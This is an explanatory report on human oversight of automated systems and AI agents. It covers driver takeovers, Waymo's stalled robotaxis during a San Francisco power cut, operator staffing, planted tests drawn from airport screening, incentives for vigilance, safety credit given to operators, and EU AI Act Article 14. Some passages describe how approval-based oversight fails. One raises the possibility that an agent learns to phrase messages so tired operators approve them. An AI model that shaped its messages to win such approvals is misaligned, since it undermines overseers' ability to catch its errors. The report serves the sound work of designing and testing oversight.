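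Situation awareness means knowing what is happening around you and what is likely to happen next. Takeover experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds to take control, but Liang and colleagues report that drivers in a 2013 experiment had low situation awareness when they had only that long. This fits Bainbridge's argument that operators lose track of a process when a machine runs it. However, researchers would have to compare these drivers with people who had been driving by hand to measure how much of the loss automation caused. Bainbridge's plant operators needed minutes before a shift to understand what the process was doing, and someone who returns to an agent after hours of other work may need minutes too.

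The meta-analysis can't show whether people respond more slowly the longer the car drives itself, because too few papers recorded how long the automation had been on. It does show that people responded a full second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Since 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, the overall average of 2.72 seconds includes many practised responses. An operator who has had no takeover for six months is more like a participant facing the first one, and will probably take longer than the average.

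Loss of skill is harder to study with these experiments. Most participants presumably still drove their own cars by hand outside the experiment, so their skills had no chance to fade. The results are therefore not evidence against Bainbridge's prediction that months of monitoring erode skill, and they may overestimate how well people would drive after that long.

### What happens if nobody answers

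However generous the time budget, some escalations will go unanswered. The no-answer default is what the system does then.

| No-answer default | When it is suitable | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The harm would be small or easy to undo | A real danger runs its course |
| Stop at once | Stopping is safe anywhere | The stop itself may cause harm, as in fast traffic |
| Slow to a safe state | The system can still work safely for a while | A fault may leave it unable to do so |
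| Hold the action | The action can wait | Delay does harm, or the answer comes after the situation has changed |
| Pass it to a second person | There is time for a second response | The second person is away, slow or busy too |

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires a car to stop gradually if the driver doesn't take over when asked. It covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's help at up to 130 km/h, on roads that have a barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. When the car reaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, which tells the driver to take over, and keeps driving. It must make the demand more insistent within four seconds. If the driver hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally no harder than 4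 m/s². It stops in its own lane unless it can change lanes and reach a safer place.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at that rate, so it needs about 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre to stop if it does not slow down earlier. For an event it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake hard or swerve without waiting for the driver. If a severe fault leaves it unable to do all this, it may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately. Otherwise, waiting ten seconds is acceptable because avoiding a crash does not depend on the driver's answer.

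The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to respond. If the driver is out of the seat for more than a second, the car must issue a transition demand. It must also have detected at least two signs of an available driver, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, it warns the driver and issues the demand after at most 15 seconds. A car whose driver fell unconscious at 130 km/h could thus take about 64 seconds to stop: 30 to detect the problem, 15 for warnings, 10 for the transition demand and 9 for braking. Unlike the Waterfall train, the car would control its own speed and steering during that time.

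An AI agent can often hold an action more easily than a car can, because a command to delete a database can wait an hour for an answer. But a pause halfway through moving customer records from one system to another may leave both unusable, so the agent should ask before it starts. Delay also does harm when the action is urgent, such as cancelling a stolen password. An approval can also go out of date. If an agent asks on Friday to delete an unused server and the operator agrees on Monday, someone may have started using it over the weekend, so the software should check that the server is still unused before deleting it.

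Passing the request to a colleague helps less than it seems to. If two people are each available 95% of the time and their absences are unrelated, they both miss one request in 400. If half of each person's absences have a shared cause, such as a team meeting, they both miss about one in 40. The second person also needs time to respond, and the controller at Jumperkine took 42 seconds just to begin a call.

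### Which failures a default repairs

The illustrative operator in the first section averted 73% of harms. Holding every escalated action would remove two of the four factors from that calculation, because the operator could come back later and answer as slowly as necessary. The chance of averting harm would then depend only on whether the system escalates and whether the operator judges rightly:

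0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86

But if the operator refuses only 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, the hold would raise the chance of averting harm only from 0.11 to 0.13. The hold protects against an operator who is absent or slow, but barely helps when the operator is present and approves commands by reflex. For the same reason, the automatic brake on the Port Hedland train did not help.

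A system could also apply its no-answer default when an approval arrives faster than anyone could read the command. This would catch some reflexive approvals, but people would probably learn to wait a moment before clicking, so the rule wouldn't ensure that they read the command.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis normally stop at a dark signal and take turns with other cars. Sometimes, however, they send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait until someone answers. Waiting is a sensible default for a single car that gets an answer within seconds.

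Waymo (2026) told California's transport regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above the usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

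The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area during those 11 hours. In over 96% of them the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers. But the 96% is not very reassuring, because a car that drove on after two minutes counts the same as one that drove on after forty.

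*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account by San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA) of a city hearing in March 2026, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. It also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to be the number of stops rather than the number of cars.

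Waymo's emergency telephone line became overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and in at least one case emergency workers waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The line was a second way to reach a person, but the same power cut that delayed answers to the cars also caused the city's calls.

The cars could still handle dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. It also says that the company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to its current scale. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

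The default also applied to each car separately, without accounting for the cars around it. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Answering requests one by one may not clear such a jam.

### Staffing for requests that arrive together

A company can estimate how many operators it needs by multiplying requests per minute by the minutes each one takes. If a fleet sends five requests a minute and each takes one minute, five operators will be busy on average. With seven on duty, the standard queueing formula for unrelated requests gives an average wait of ten seconds, so seven operators seem ample.

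Suppose a power cut makes 100 cars send requests at once. This adds only 1.4% to the day's 7,200 requests, but the last of those cars will wait about 14 minutes. If requests instead triple to 15 a minute for half an hour, the seven operators will fall behind by eight requests every minute, leaving 240 cars waiting at the end.

| Operators on duty | Average wait on a normal day | Longest wait after 100 extra requests at once | Longest wait if requests triple for 30 minutes | Time to clear the backlog after those 30 minutes |
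|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 seconds | 14 minutes | 34 minutes | 2 hours |
| 10 | under 1 second | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 20 | under 1 second | 4 minutes | no lasting backlog | none |

The waits in a real fleet would differ, because a stuck car stops sending new requests, while the traffic jam it creates may cause other cars to send them. But the table shows why average demand is a poor basis for staffing when escalations share a cause. On a normal day, seven operators answer almost as quickly as 20. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), a mathematical study of remote help for driverless cars, sets staffing by the probability that requests will exceed capacity. It finds that batches have a strong effect, and suggests that a rapid burst of separate requests may have nearly the same effect.

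At the March hearing, Waymo declined to tell the city its ratio of remote operators to cars. Waymo (2026) had reported in February that about 70 operators were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each request takes one minute, 829 cars that each send one every 12 minutes would keep all 70 operators busy, leaving nobody for other cities.

Hiring enough people for the worst day is expensive, and the 20 operators in the example would be idle three-quarters of the time on all other days. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars there ask for help with dark signals less often. One decision by a person can replace hundreds, but a mistake would also affect hundreds of cars. Having a second person check such a decision is worthwhile, since it comes up so rarely.

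That remedy works only for causes the company has foreseen. In November 2026, Waymo again paused its San Francisco service when several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The cars couldn't get through the water, so more operators might not have helped much.

A warning based on the queue doesn't require knowing why requests have increased. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a company could add one for all requests. When requests triple in the example with seven operators, it takes less than two minutes for the expected wait to exceed two minutes. The system could then change its default, for instance by sending cars to park before they reach the affected junctions.

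Companies that run many AI agents could face the same problem. If a cloud service fails, 200 agents may ask for instructions within a minute. Holding their actions would keep them from doing damage, but the operator would have 200 prompts to answer and a strong incentive to approve them without reading them. Software that grouped the prompts by cause could let the operator pause all the affected agents with one decision and examine the few remaining requests carefully.

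## Testing operators and keeping them reliable

A company can measure how well its operators catch rare dangers by planting artificial ones in their live work. In Anthropic's experiment, each of the 1,053 testers got one planted event. That was enough to estimate the group's average, but one result is almost no evidence of how well an individual performs. Airports test the same people hundreds of times a year, so they have much better evidence of what planted events can measure.

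### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners look for weapons and bombs in X-ray images of bags. To test them, threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray of a prohibited item to the image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of these tests at one European airport, covering 1,199,838 planted images and 728 screeners.

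The software aimed to add an item to 2.9% of bags and chose the item and its position at random. It drew on two libraries of about 1,000 images each. In each library, about 600 images showed bombs and the rest showed guns, knives and other items. Each item appeared from four angles, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. Managers can usually change how often the tests appear, which kinds of threat they include and how long screeners have to decide, according to *Threat Image Projection*, an information sheet from the manufacturer Rapiscan.

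A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff search the bag or test it for explosives. The screener's score is the share of fictional items they detect. European rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

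Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate false-alarm rates alongside these scores, because screeners also rejected many bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid. Other systems insert images of whole bags, some harmless, so that managers can measure false alarms and calculate d′ and c. To measure false alarms among people who approve an agent's commands, a company could plant harmless commands that look alarming.

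Test scores are useful for comparing people only if a second set of tests would rank them similarly. Reliability measures this as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. In the first six months, each screener had to take 93 tests for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for comparing groups. In the last six months, the number of tests needed had doubled to 189, because most screeners were scoring so highly that their scores differed little. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

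Decisions about individuals call for a reliability of at least 0.8, and reaching that level took an average of 214 tests. Less reliable scores can make retraining seem to work when it doesn't. Suppose the average hit rate is 85%, and one screener scores 65% on a set of tests with a reliability of 0.7. Part of that low score is probably bad luck, so the best prediction for the next set is 71% even without training. To find out how much the training helped, an airport would have to compare retrained screeners with similar ones who were not retrained.

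### Covert tests with real objects

In a covert test, somebody tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared the results of 1,184 covert tests with the same screeners' scores on planted images. Screeners who did better on the images also did better on the covert tests. According to their model, a screener who scored one standard deviation above average on the images would have about an 87% chance of catching a gun in the simplest kind of covert test, compared with about 82% for an average scorer. An earlier study they cite found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another.

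Planted images are therefore useful for comparing screeners, or the same screener over time, but the detection rates overestimate how many real threats people would catch. Screeners detected an average of 79% of the objects in covert tests and a larger share of the planted images. The 79% also depends on what the testers chose to hide. Under the same model, a screener with an average score has a 61% chance of catching a gun in a test of medium complexity and a 35% chance in the most complex kind.

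Covert tests also check parts of the job that planted images can't, such as whether staff search a bag properly after the screener rejects it. And they counter a bad habit that planted images may create. Screeners who only ever see fictional threats may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them that what they saw was not a test. An operator who refuses an agent's command and is then told it wasn't planted could likewise assume the command was safe, so that message should lead to an investigation.

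The drawback of covert tests is the effort they take. The airport ran about one for every thousand planted images, and the screeners in the comparison had an average of only 2.5 each. A company could similarly use planted commands every week and, a few times a year, stage a whole incident, including the alarm, the telephone call and the recovery, on a copy of the live system.

Either kind of test can measure together, during an actual night shift, whether operators are there to answer an alarm, how well they judge it and how quickly they respond. Neither measures how often the system would escalate a real danger to them.

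### How many tests are enough

If an operator's true miss rate is 5%, the chance of catching n planted dangers in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n is 59. So 59 catches in a row show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 catches in a row, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

A company that allows one miss needs 93 tests to show a miss rate below 5%, and one that allows two needs 124. It must choose the rule in advance, because if it restarts the count after every miss, even a poor operator will eventually catch 59 in a row. Good operators will also fail the 59-test version quite often, since someone who misses only 1% of dangers has a 45% chance of missing at least one.

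At one test a week, 59 tests take more than 13 months and 299 take almost six years. By day 180 the operator has had about 25 tests, and catching all of them shows only that the miss rate is below about 11%. That rate is also an average over the six months, so it could hide a recent decline in performance.

Airports can measure each screener's performance because the screeners averaged 345 tests every six months. A developer who answered 20 prompts a day, 3% of them planted, would reach 59 tests in about 20 working weeks. For someone who receives one alarm a month, no reasonable number of planted alarms would be enough.

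Pooling operators' results makes testing much faster but can hide a weak operator. Twenty operators who each take one test a week complete 60 tests in three weeks. If they catch all 60, the company can be confident that the group's average miss rate is below 5%. But suppose 19 of them never miss and one misses half the time. The average is then 2.5%, and there is a one in eight chance that the weak operator will catch all three of their tests while still missing half the real dangers on their shifts.

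Pooling results can also hide differences between dangers. If all 60 tests use the same three commands, the company learns only how operators respond to those three, however many people it tests. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining many results before judging a screener, and using a large image library that represents the items screeners have to detect. A company should also break down pooled results by shift and length of service, since the results of experienced day workers could hide the failures of newcomers at night.

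### Tests also change the operator

Planting dangerous commands as tests means the operator sees danger more often, which should counteract the tendency to miss rare targets. The table shows the effect on a rational operator when one real command in 10,000 is dangerous. The operator has a d′ of 2, can't recognise the tests, and treats missing any dangerous command, real or planted, as 50 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

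| Planted commands | Real dangers caught | Harmless commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 500 | 45% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 50 | 84% | 16% |

The operator catches more dangers only by refusing more harmless commands. In this example, planting one command in 500 is worthwhile only if a real miss costs the company more than about 400 times as much as a needless refusal. For one in 50, a miss must cost about 2,000 times as much. Losing a production database could easily be that costly, but overwriting a draft would not be.

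In 2007 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, detection increased only when the researchers interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right.

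*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the procedure. Participants first practised on 300 simulated X-rays of bags, half of which contained a target. They then searched 1,000 bags without feedback, and only 2% of these contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 bags among them, half with targets and all with feedback. Participants missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the frequent ones, but they raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same. In later studies of airport screeners and of laboratory staff who look for cervical cancer, bursts also raised d′.

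Feedback seems to be essential if earlier cases are to change how people judge later ones. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 volunteers used a phone app to judge whether skin lesions were cancerous, in blocks of 80 images. After a block with feedback, they were more ready to report cancer in the next block if half the lesions had been cancerous, and more reluctant if 20% had been. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block, whatever the share of cancers.

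So a company should tell operators how they did on dangerous commands planted as tests, but avoid confirming after every ordinary approval that the command was harmless, because that could make operators more reluctant to refuse one. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which researchers told people they had missed more targets than they really had, which led them to report more. Planted tests can have a similar effect without false feedback.

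It is unclear how long the benefit lasts. Chen and Howe cite experiments in which it wore off after a few dozen images. Wolfe found it just as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first half, and saw no sign that it faded when people waited hours or days. But only 16% of Wolfe's data came from blocks more than a day apart, and the two blocks used nearly the same task. A burst of practice before each shift is a reasonable precaution, and 40 commands at ten seconds each would take about seven minutes.

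### When test results mislead

Operators may learn to recognise the tests. In one study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought that about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied themselves, the average hit rate rose over the four years, but they couldn't tell from the data whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had got to know the images. An airport could check by comparing hit rates for new images with those for old ones of similar difficulty.

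Operators overseeing AI agents might recognize tests if the planted commands always look absurd or have nothing to do with the current task. The agent's own past mistakes make better tests. Yin, Su and Li (2026) suggest in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that reviewers be shown real AI errors that people have since corrected, because reviewers can spot such a test only by checking the AI's work. The message that misled Grigorev would make a good test.

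People can be told that tests exist. Chen and Howe told participants that they had added images with targets to make targets more common. Participants still seemed to become more willing to report a target, although only 13 people did the task in both conditions.

Tests take time and can also slow decisions about other cases. Chen and Howe's participants took 23 seconds to decide that an image was clear, compared with 14 seconds when there were no planted images. Planted images made up about four in ten of the total in that study. At an airport's rate of 2.9%, the extra work is small. A few tests might also improve an overloaded alarm system. The detector described earlier produces 101 alarms a day, of which 0.9% are true. Five planted alarms would add 5% to the workload but raise the share of alarms that are either true or planted to 5.6%. That is above the 2% at which it becomes rational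 to answer every alarm, if the operator cares about missing a test as much as missing a real danger.

The most serious objection to testing operators with planted dangers is that success may not carry over to new ones. In the 2007 experiments, frequently showing people one kind of tool helped them find a rarer tool, but frequently showing them a water bottle did not help them find a rare gun. Tests with database deletions may therefore leave an operator no better at noticing a swapped infrastructure record. A company can measure part of this problem by leaving one category of danger out of all training and early tests and then planting it months later, but it can't plant a failure that nobody has imagined.

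### Why vigilance gets more expensive

Tests can show that operators have stopped checking, but the company still has to give them a reason to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that this gets harder as AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

A simple case shows how it works. Let p be the chance that the AI makes an error. Suppose that careful checking catches every error but costs the operator effort worth $1, and that an operator who doesn't check catches nothing. The company can't see whether the operator checks, so it pays a bonus R whenever the final result is correct. An operator who doesn't check still earns R with probability 1 − p. Checking raises that probability to 1, so it is worthwhile only if

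R − (1 − p)R ≥ $1, or R ≥ $1/p

If the AI is wrong in one case in 20, the bonus must be at least $20. If it is wrong in one in 1,000, the bonus must be $1,000, and the company has to pay it in nearly every case because nearly every result is correct.

Yin and colleagues prove a result that they say includes Bastani and Cachon's as a special case. When pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the cost of maintaining a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. Random spot checks of ordinary work don't avoid this, because most of them also find nothing wrong. With more complicated bonuses, the cost still grows without limit as p approaches zero, but the proof guarantees only that it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p, which is far slower.

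The proof covers only payments that depend on whether the final result was correct. A company could instead pay for each error the operator catches. A bounty of $1,000, paid once in 1,000 cases, costs only $1 per case on average. But an operator who handled ten cases a day would wait an average of 100 days for it, and most people would want extra pay to accept such irregular income. Somebody would also have to check that each catch was genuine.

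Planted errors give operators regular rewards for checking. If 5% of cases contain a planted error and each catch earns $20, checking is worth an average of $1 per case to the operator, however rarely the AI fails. In Yin and colleagues' simplest model, effort equals the share of planted cases multiplied by the bonus, so it doesn't depend on the AI's failure rate. This assumes that operators can't recognise the tests. Yin and colleagues also assumed how people would respond to the payments and did not test that assumption on real workers.

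There is some evidence that people relax when an AI seems reliable. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. In the model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a better algorithm can lead to worse joint results because people leave more of the work to it. Still, a company that chose a worse AI would reduce errors overall only if its more attentive staff caught more additional errors than the AI added.

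Cachon says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that the price of inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better". Cachon recommends making inspection faster or easier. In the example, halving the effort of a check halves the bonus. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, companies may also benefit from AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to look.

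The model leaves out professional pride and the fear of causing a disaster, both of which make people check without a bonus. It also doesn't explain failures by operators who check but lack the facts they need. Grigorev, for example, already had every incentive to protect his own database but was missing a crucial fact. Better pay would help only operators who don't check.

### Breaks, manual work and second reviewers

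Breaks are the best-supported way to restore attention within a watch, with evidence starting from Mackworth's experiments. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of planted images at airport checkpoints in which hit rates dropped by 2% after ten minutes under a high workload, then fell faster as the shift went on. The study shows the decline in people doing their real job, but not what length of break is best.

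Rotation gives people a rest from one task while they do another. The screeners Buser and colleagues studied changed positions about every 20 minutes, but the study did not compare this with other schedules. Rotating between different tasks is more likely to help than moving from one agent's prompts to another's, which is the same work. For continuous watching, 20 minutes is a sensible starting point that a company can check with its own planted tests.

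Regular manual work is meant to preserve the skill and knowledge that Bainbridge expected operators to lose. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. The reasoning is sound, especially for operators who may have to take over the task, but they don't report testing whether the practice helps people catch more dangers. An engineer who plans one deployment by hand each month would also have a better idea of what an agent's plan should look like. The company could test whether this helps by assigning manual work to a random half of its operators and comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

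Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does according to the operator's state or workload. It might hold back minor alerts during a busy period, or return a task to someone who has had nothing to do for an hour. It has less evidence from real work than the other remedies here. Parasuraman's participants caught more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing, which suggests that variety can keep people checking, but deliberately making a safety system less reliable is a poor way to get that benefit. Mitchell and colleagues only propose agents that would adjust to signs of fatigue.

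Adding a second reviewer may add little protection. In the 2007 experiments, two people who searched the same images missed about as many targets as the better of the two did alone, because they tended to miss the same ones. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of dangers. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. If half of each person's misses are dangers that anyone would overlook, both will miss about 18%. If each also relaxes because the other is there, and so misses 45%, both will miss about 26%, only slightly less than the 30% that one careful reviewer would miss alone.

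Chen and Howe compared double reading with planted images at roughly equal workload. In one condition, two people looked at each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person looked at each image and used the time saved to look at planted ones. People who saw planted images probably caught more targets but also raised more false alarms, and neither experiment showed a convincing gain in d′. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. A company that already has two reviewers therefore shouldn't assume it can replace one with planted tests without drawbacks.

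A second reviewer is more useful when they have different information from the first. One might read the agent's plan while the other sees only the list of resources the agent will delete. Each should record a decision before seeing the other's, and neither should benefit from approving quickly. The company can then plant errors in the material both reviewers check and count how often both miss the same one.

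### Warning signs in the logs

Planted tests are infrequent, so companies would like to notice a decline in reliability from records they already keep. Mitchell and colleagues suggest several signs, the most intuitive being that people spend less time on each review while their approval rate stays the same.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter but approvals stay constant | The operator has learned to read the prompts faster | Not shown to predict missed dangers |
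| Reviews take no longer when the agent's work is more complex | The measure of complexity is poor | Not shown to predict missed dangers |
| The operator disagrees less often | The agent has improved | Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more, but they may have lacked time |
| The operator stops asking for more information when the stakes rise | The prompts already contain it | New proposal |
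| The operator answers alerts more slowly | The shift is busier | Seen before railway accidents, but alert drivers may do it too |
| The operator misses more planted dangers | The tests have become harder | Hit rates predicted covert-test results at one airport |

Only the last sign has been checked against something close to a real danger. Mitchell and colleagues also propose watching whether an agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as the operator tires. This could reveal that training had taught the agent to get approvals from tired people, but the idea is also new and untested.

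A company can test the other signs against its own planted events. For example, it could compare operators whose review time has recently halved with those whose time has stayed the same. If the faster group misses 40% of planted dangers and the other group misses 20%, about 80 tests in each group would give the company a good chance of detecting the difference. A team of 20 with one test each a week could complete that many in two months if the groups were equally large. If a sign does predict misses, the company can use it to decide who needs a break or extra tests, without waiting months for each person's own results.

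The signs may become unreliable once they have consequences for operators. Operators who know that short reviews count against them can leave a prompt open while they read their email. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that these records are a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge performance in general. Operators would then have a reason to hide their fatigue. A company that wants accurate data should keep the records out of pay reviews and respond to the first signs of decline with rest or practice rather than punishment.

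## Deciding how much safety credit the human deserves

A company that has tested its operators still has to decide how much to rely on them. If someone reviews every deletion, the company may conclude that it doesn't need a second backup, or give the agent access to more valuable systems. Safety engineers call this taking credit for a protection, because they assume in the risk assessment that the protection lowers the risk. If the company gives an operator too much credit and drops protections that would have worked, the system can end up less safe than it would be with no operator.

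### How nuclear and chemical plants count their operators

For decades, nuclear engineers have estimated the probability that operators will make errors. Swain and Guttmann (1980) compiled the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (NUREG/CR-1278) for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An analyst using it divides a task into steps, such as noticing an alarm, reading a gauge and closing a valve. The analyst then estimates the probability of an error at each step, adjusts it for conditions such as stress, and combines the results. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) explains how to do this as part of a wider risk assessment.

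The handbook's alarm tables give the probability that an operator fails to respond to an alarm. This probability rises with the number of alarms that sound at about the same time, so an operator who would almost certainly respond to a single alarm may well miss it among 20 others. The tables don't account for an operator who has learned from six months of false alarms that the next one is probably false too.

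Chemical plants commonly use a simpler method, layer of protection analysis, which IEC (2016) covers in an annex to IEC 61511, the international standard on safety systems for process plants. The analyst estimates how often something will go wrong and multiplies that by the chance that each layer of protection fails. Analysts conventionally credit an operator's response to an alarm with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, which means assuming that the response fails at least one time in ten.

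Suppose a faulty controller would overfill a tank once every ten years. An operator who hears the high-level alarm fails to stop it 10% of the time, and an automatic shut-off valve fails 1% of the time. The expected frequency of an overflow is

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

or once in 10,000 years. If the operator really fails 70% of the time, it is once in about 1,400 years.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. If the same faulty sensor feeds both the controller and the alarm, the fault that starts the overflow also keeps the alarm silent, and the operator deserves no credit. Operators usually receive alarms through the plant's ordinary control system, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2008), an edition of the standard's guidance, has a separate requirement for counting that system as a layer of protection. Approval prompts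 have a similar weakness when the agent writes the description the operator relies on, because an agent that has misunderstood a command will probably also describe it wrongly.

### What these numbers are worth

Analysts often use the 0.1 failure probability without evidence that operators at their own plant respond nine times in ten. The figure is meant as a limit, but it is easy to mistake for a measurement. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* identifies nuisance alarms and alarm floods as factors that affect how dependable operators are. Two plants could therefore claim the same tenfold credit even if alarms are rare at one and sound every minute at the other.

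Better numbers are hard to get because realistic tests can disrupt a working control room. For nearly two decades, the process industry has used a questionnaire in which operators report how useful their alarms are. Their answers can help a plant find bad alarms, but they don't show whether anyone will respond to good ones.

Breaking a task into steps can also miss the reason for an error. Nuclear risk assessments have mostly estimated errors from the steps in a procedure and the time available. Assessors could instead start from the situation as the operator sees it. This would suit Grigorev's case better, since approving the deletion was reasonable for someone who didn't know about the swapped record. But a situation is much harder to turn into a probability.

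The measurements in earlier sections suggest a tenfold credit is generous. If operators miss a share m of dangers, they reduce the risk by a factor of 1/m. Airport screeners caught 79% of the objects in covert tests, which is a factor of about five. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, a factor of only 1.2, and they would have added even less behind the classifier because they tended to miss the same commands it did. A trained control-room crew with a written procedure for each alarm may do much better than either group, but a company can't use that crew's miss rate for a developer approving commands.

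There is still a good case for the limit of ten. It prevents an analyst from making a dangerous design look safe by assuming a nearly perfect operator. Tenfold is also about the most credit a company can verify by testing. With one test a week, an operator would need nearly seven months to catch 29 planted dangers in a row, which would show with 95% confidence a miss rate below 10%. Supporting a hundredfold credit would take almost six years of weekly tests without a miss.

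### What Article 14 requires

European AI law contains no comparable number. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act governs human oversight of high-risk systems. These include AI used for certain purposes listed in Annex III, in areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice, and AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products covered by Annex I. An agent that maintains an ordinary company's website would probably fall under neither annex.

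The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text as it stood in July 2026, requires the company that develops a high-risk system (the provider) to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The table lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and what a tester would want to know about each ability.

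| What overseers must be able to do | What Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies | The share of anomalies they notice |
| Remain aware that they may rely on it too much | Whether they rely on it any less |
| Interpret its output correctly | How often they do |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | How often they do so when they should |
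| Stop it so that it halts in a safe state | How long that takes |

The second row is the provision on automation bias, which requires that overseers be able to stay aware that they may be "automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. The provision doesn't require that the bias be reduced, and they warn that providers may think a notice to overseers is enough. Such a notice would probably achieve little. Mackworth's warning about a danger zone didn't improve detection, and developers who knew about problems with agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review.

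A provider could also comply by encouraging overseers to distrust the system. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this may lead people to reject correct outputs, harming the deployer and sometimes the person the decision affects. In signal detection terms, encouraging distrust would lower the criterion without improving sensitivity.

The Act's strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must each verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border control and asylum work. Even this rule does not set how many false matches they must catch.

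Article 26(2) also requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties, although the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and working conditions. Even if the provider designs a clear prompt, the deployer decides whether someone has to answer 700 of them a day. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think it plausible that deployers must also address automation bias, as far as they control its causes.

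None of these provisions expressly requires companies to measure how well operators perform. The Act's rule on AI literacy does not either. It requires companies to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since July 2026 it has stated that they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy.

Laux and Ruschemeier find a less direct basis for a duty to measure. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and they argue that this requirement means nothing if nobody assesses whether the measures work. Their reading is sensible, but it sets no threshold. A company whose operators catch 30% of dangers could argue that its oversight is effective compared with catching none.

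It would also be difficult to prove afterwards that an operator had relied too much on a system. One wrong approval doesn't prove a bias, and re-enacting the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who could check the records for signs of overreliance, such as decisions made too quickly. Planted tests would give those experts better evidence if the company had run them before the accident.

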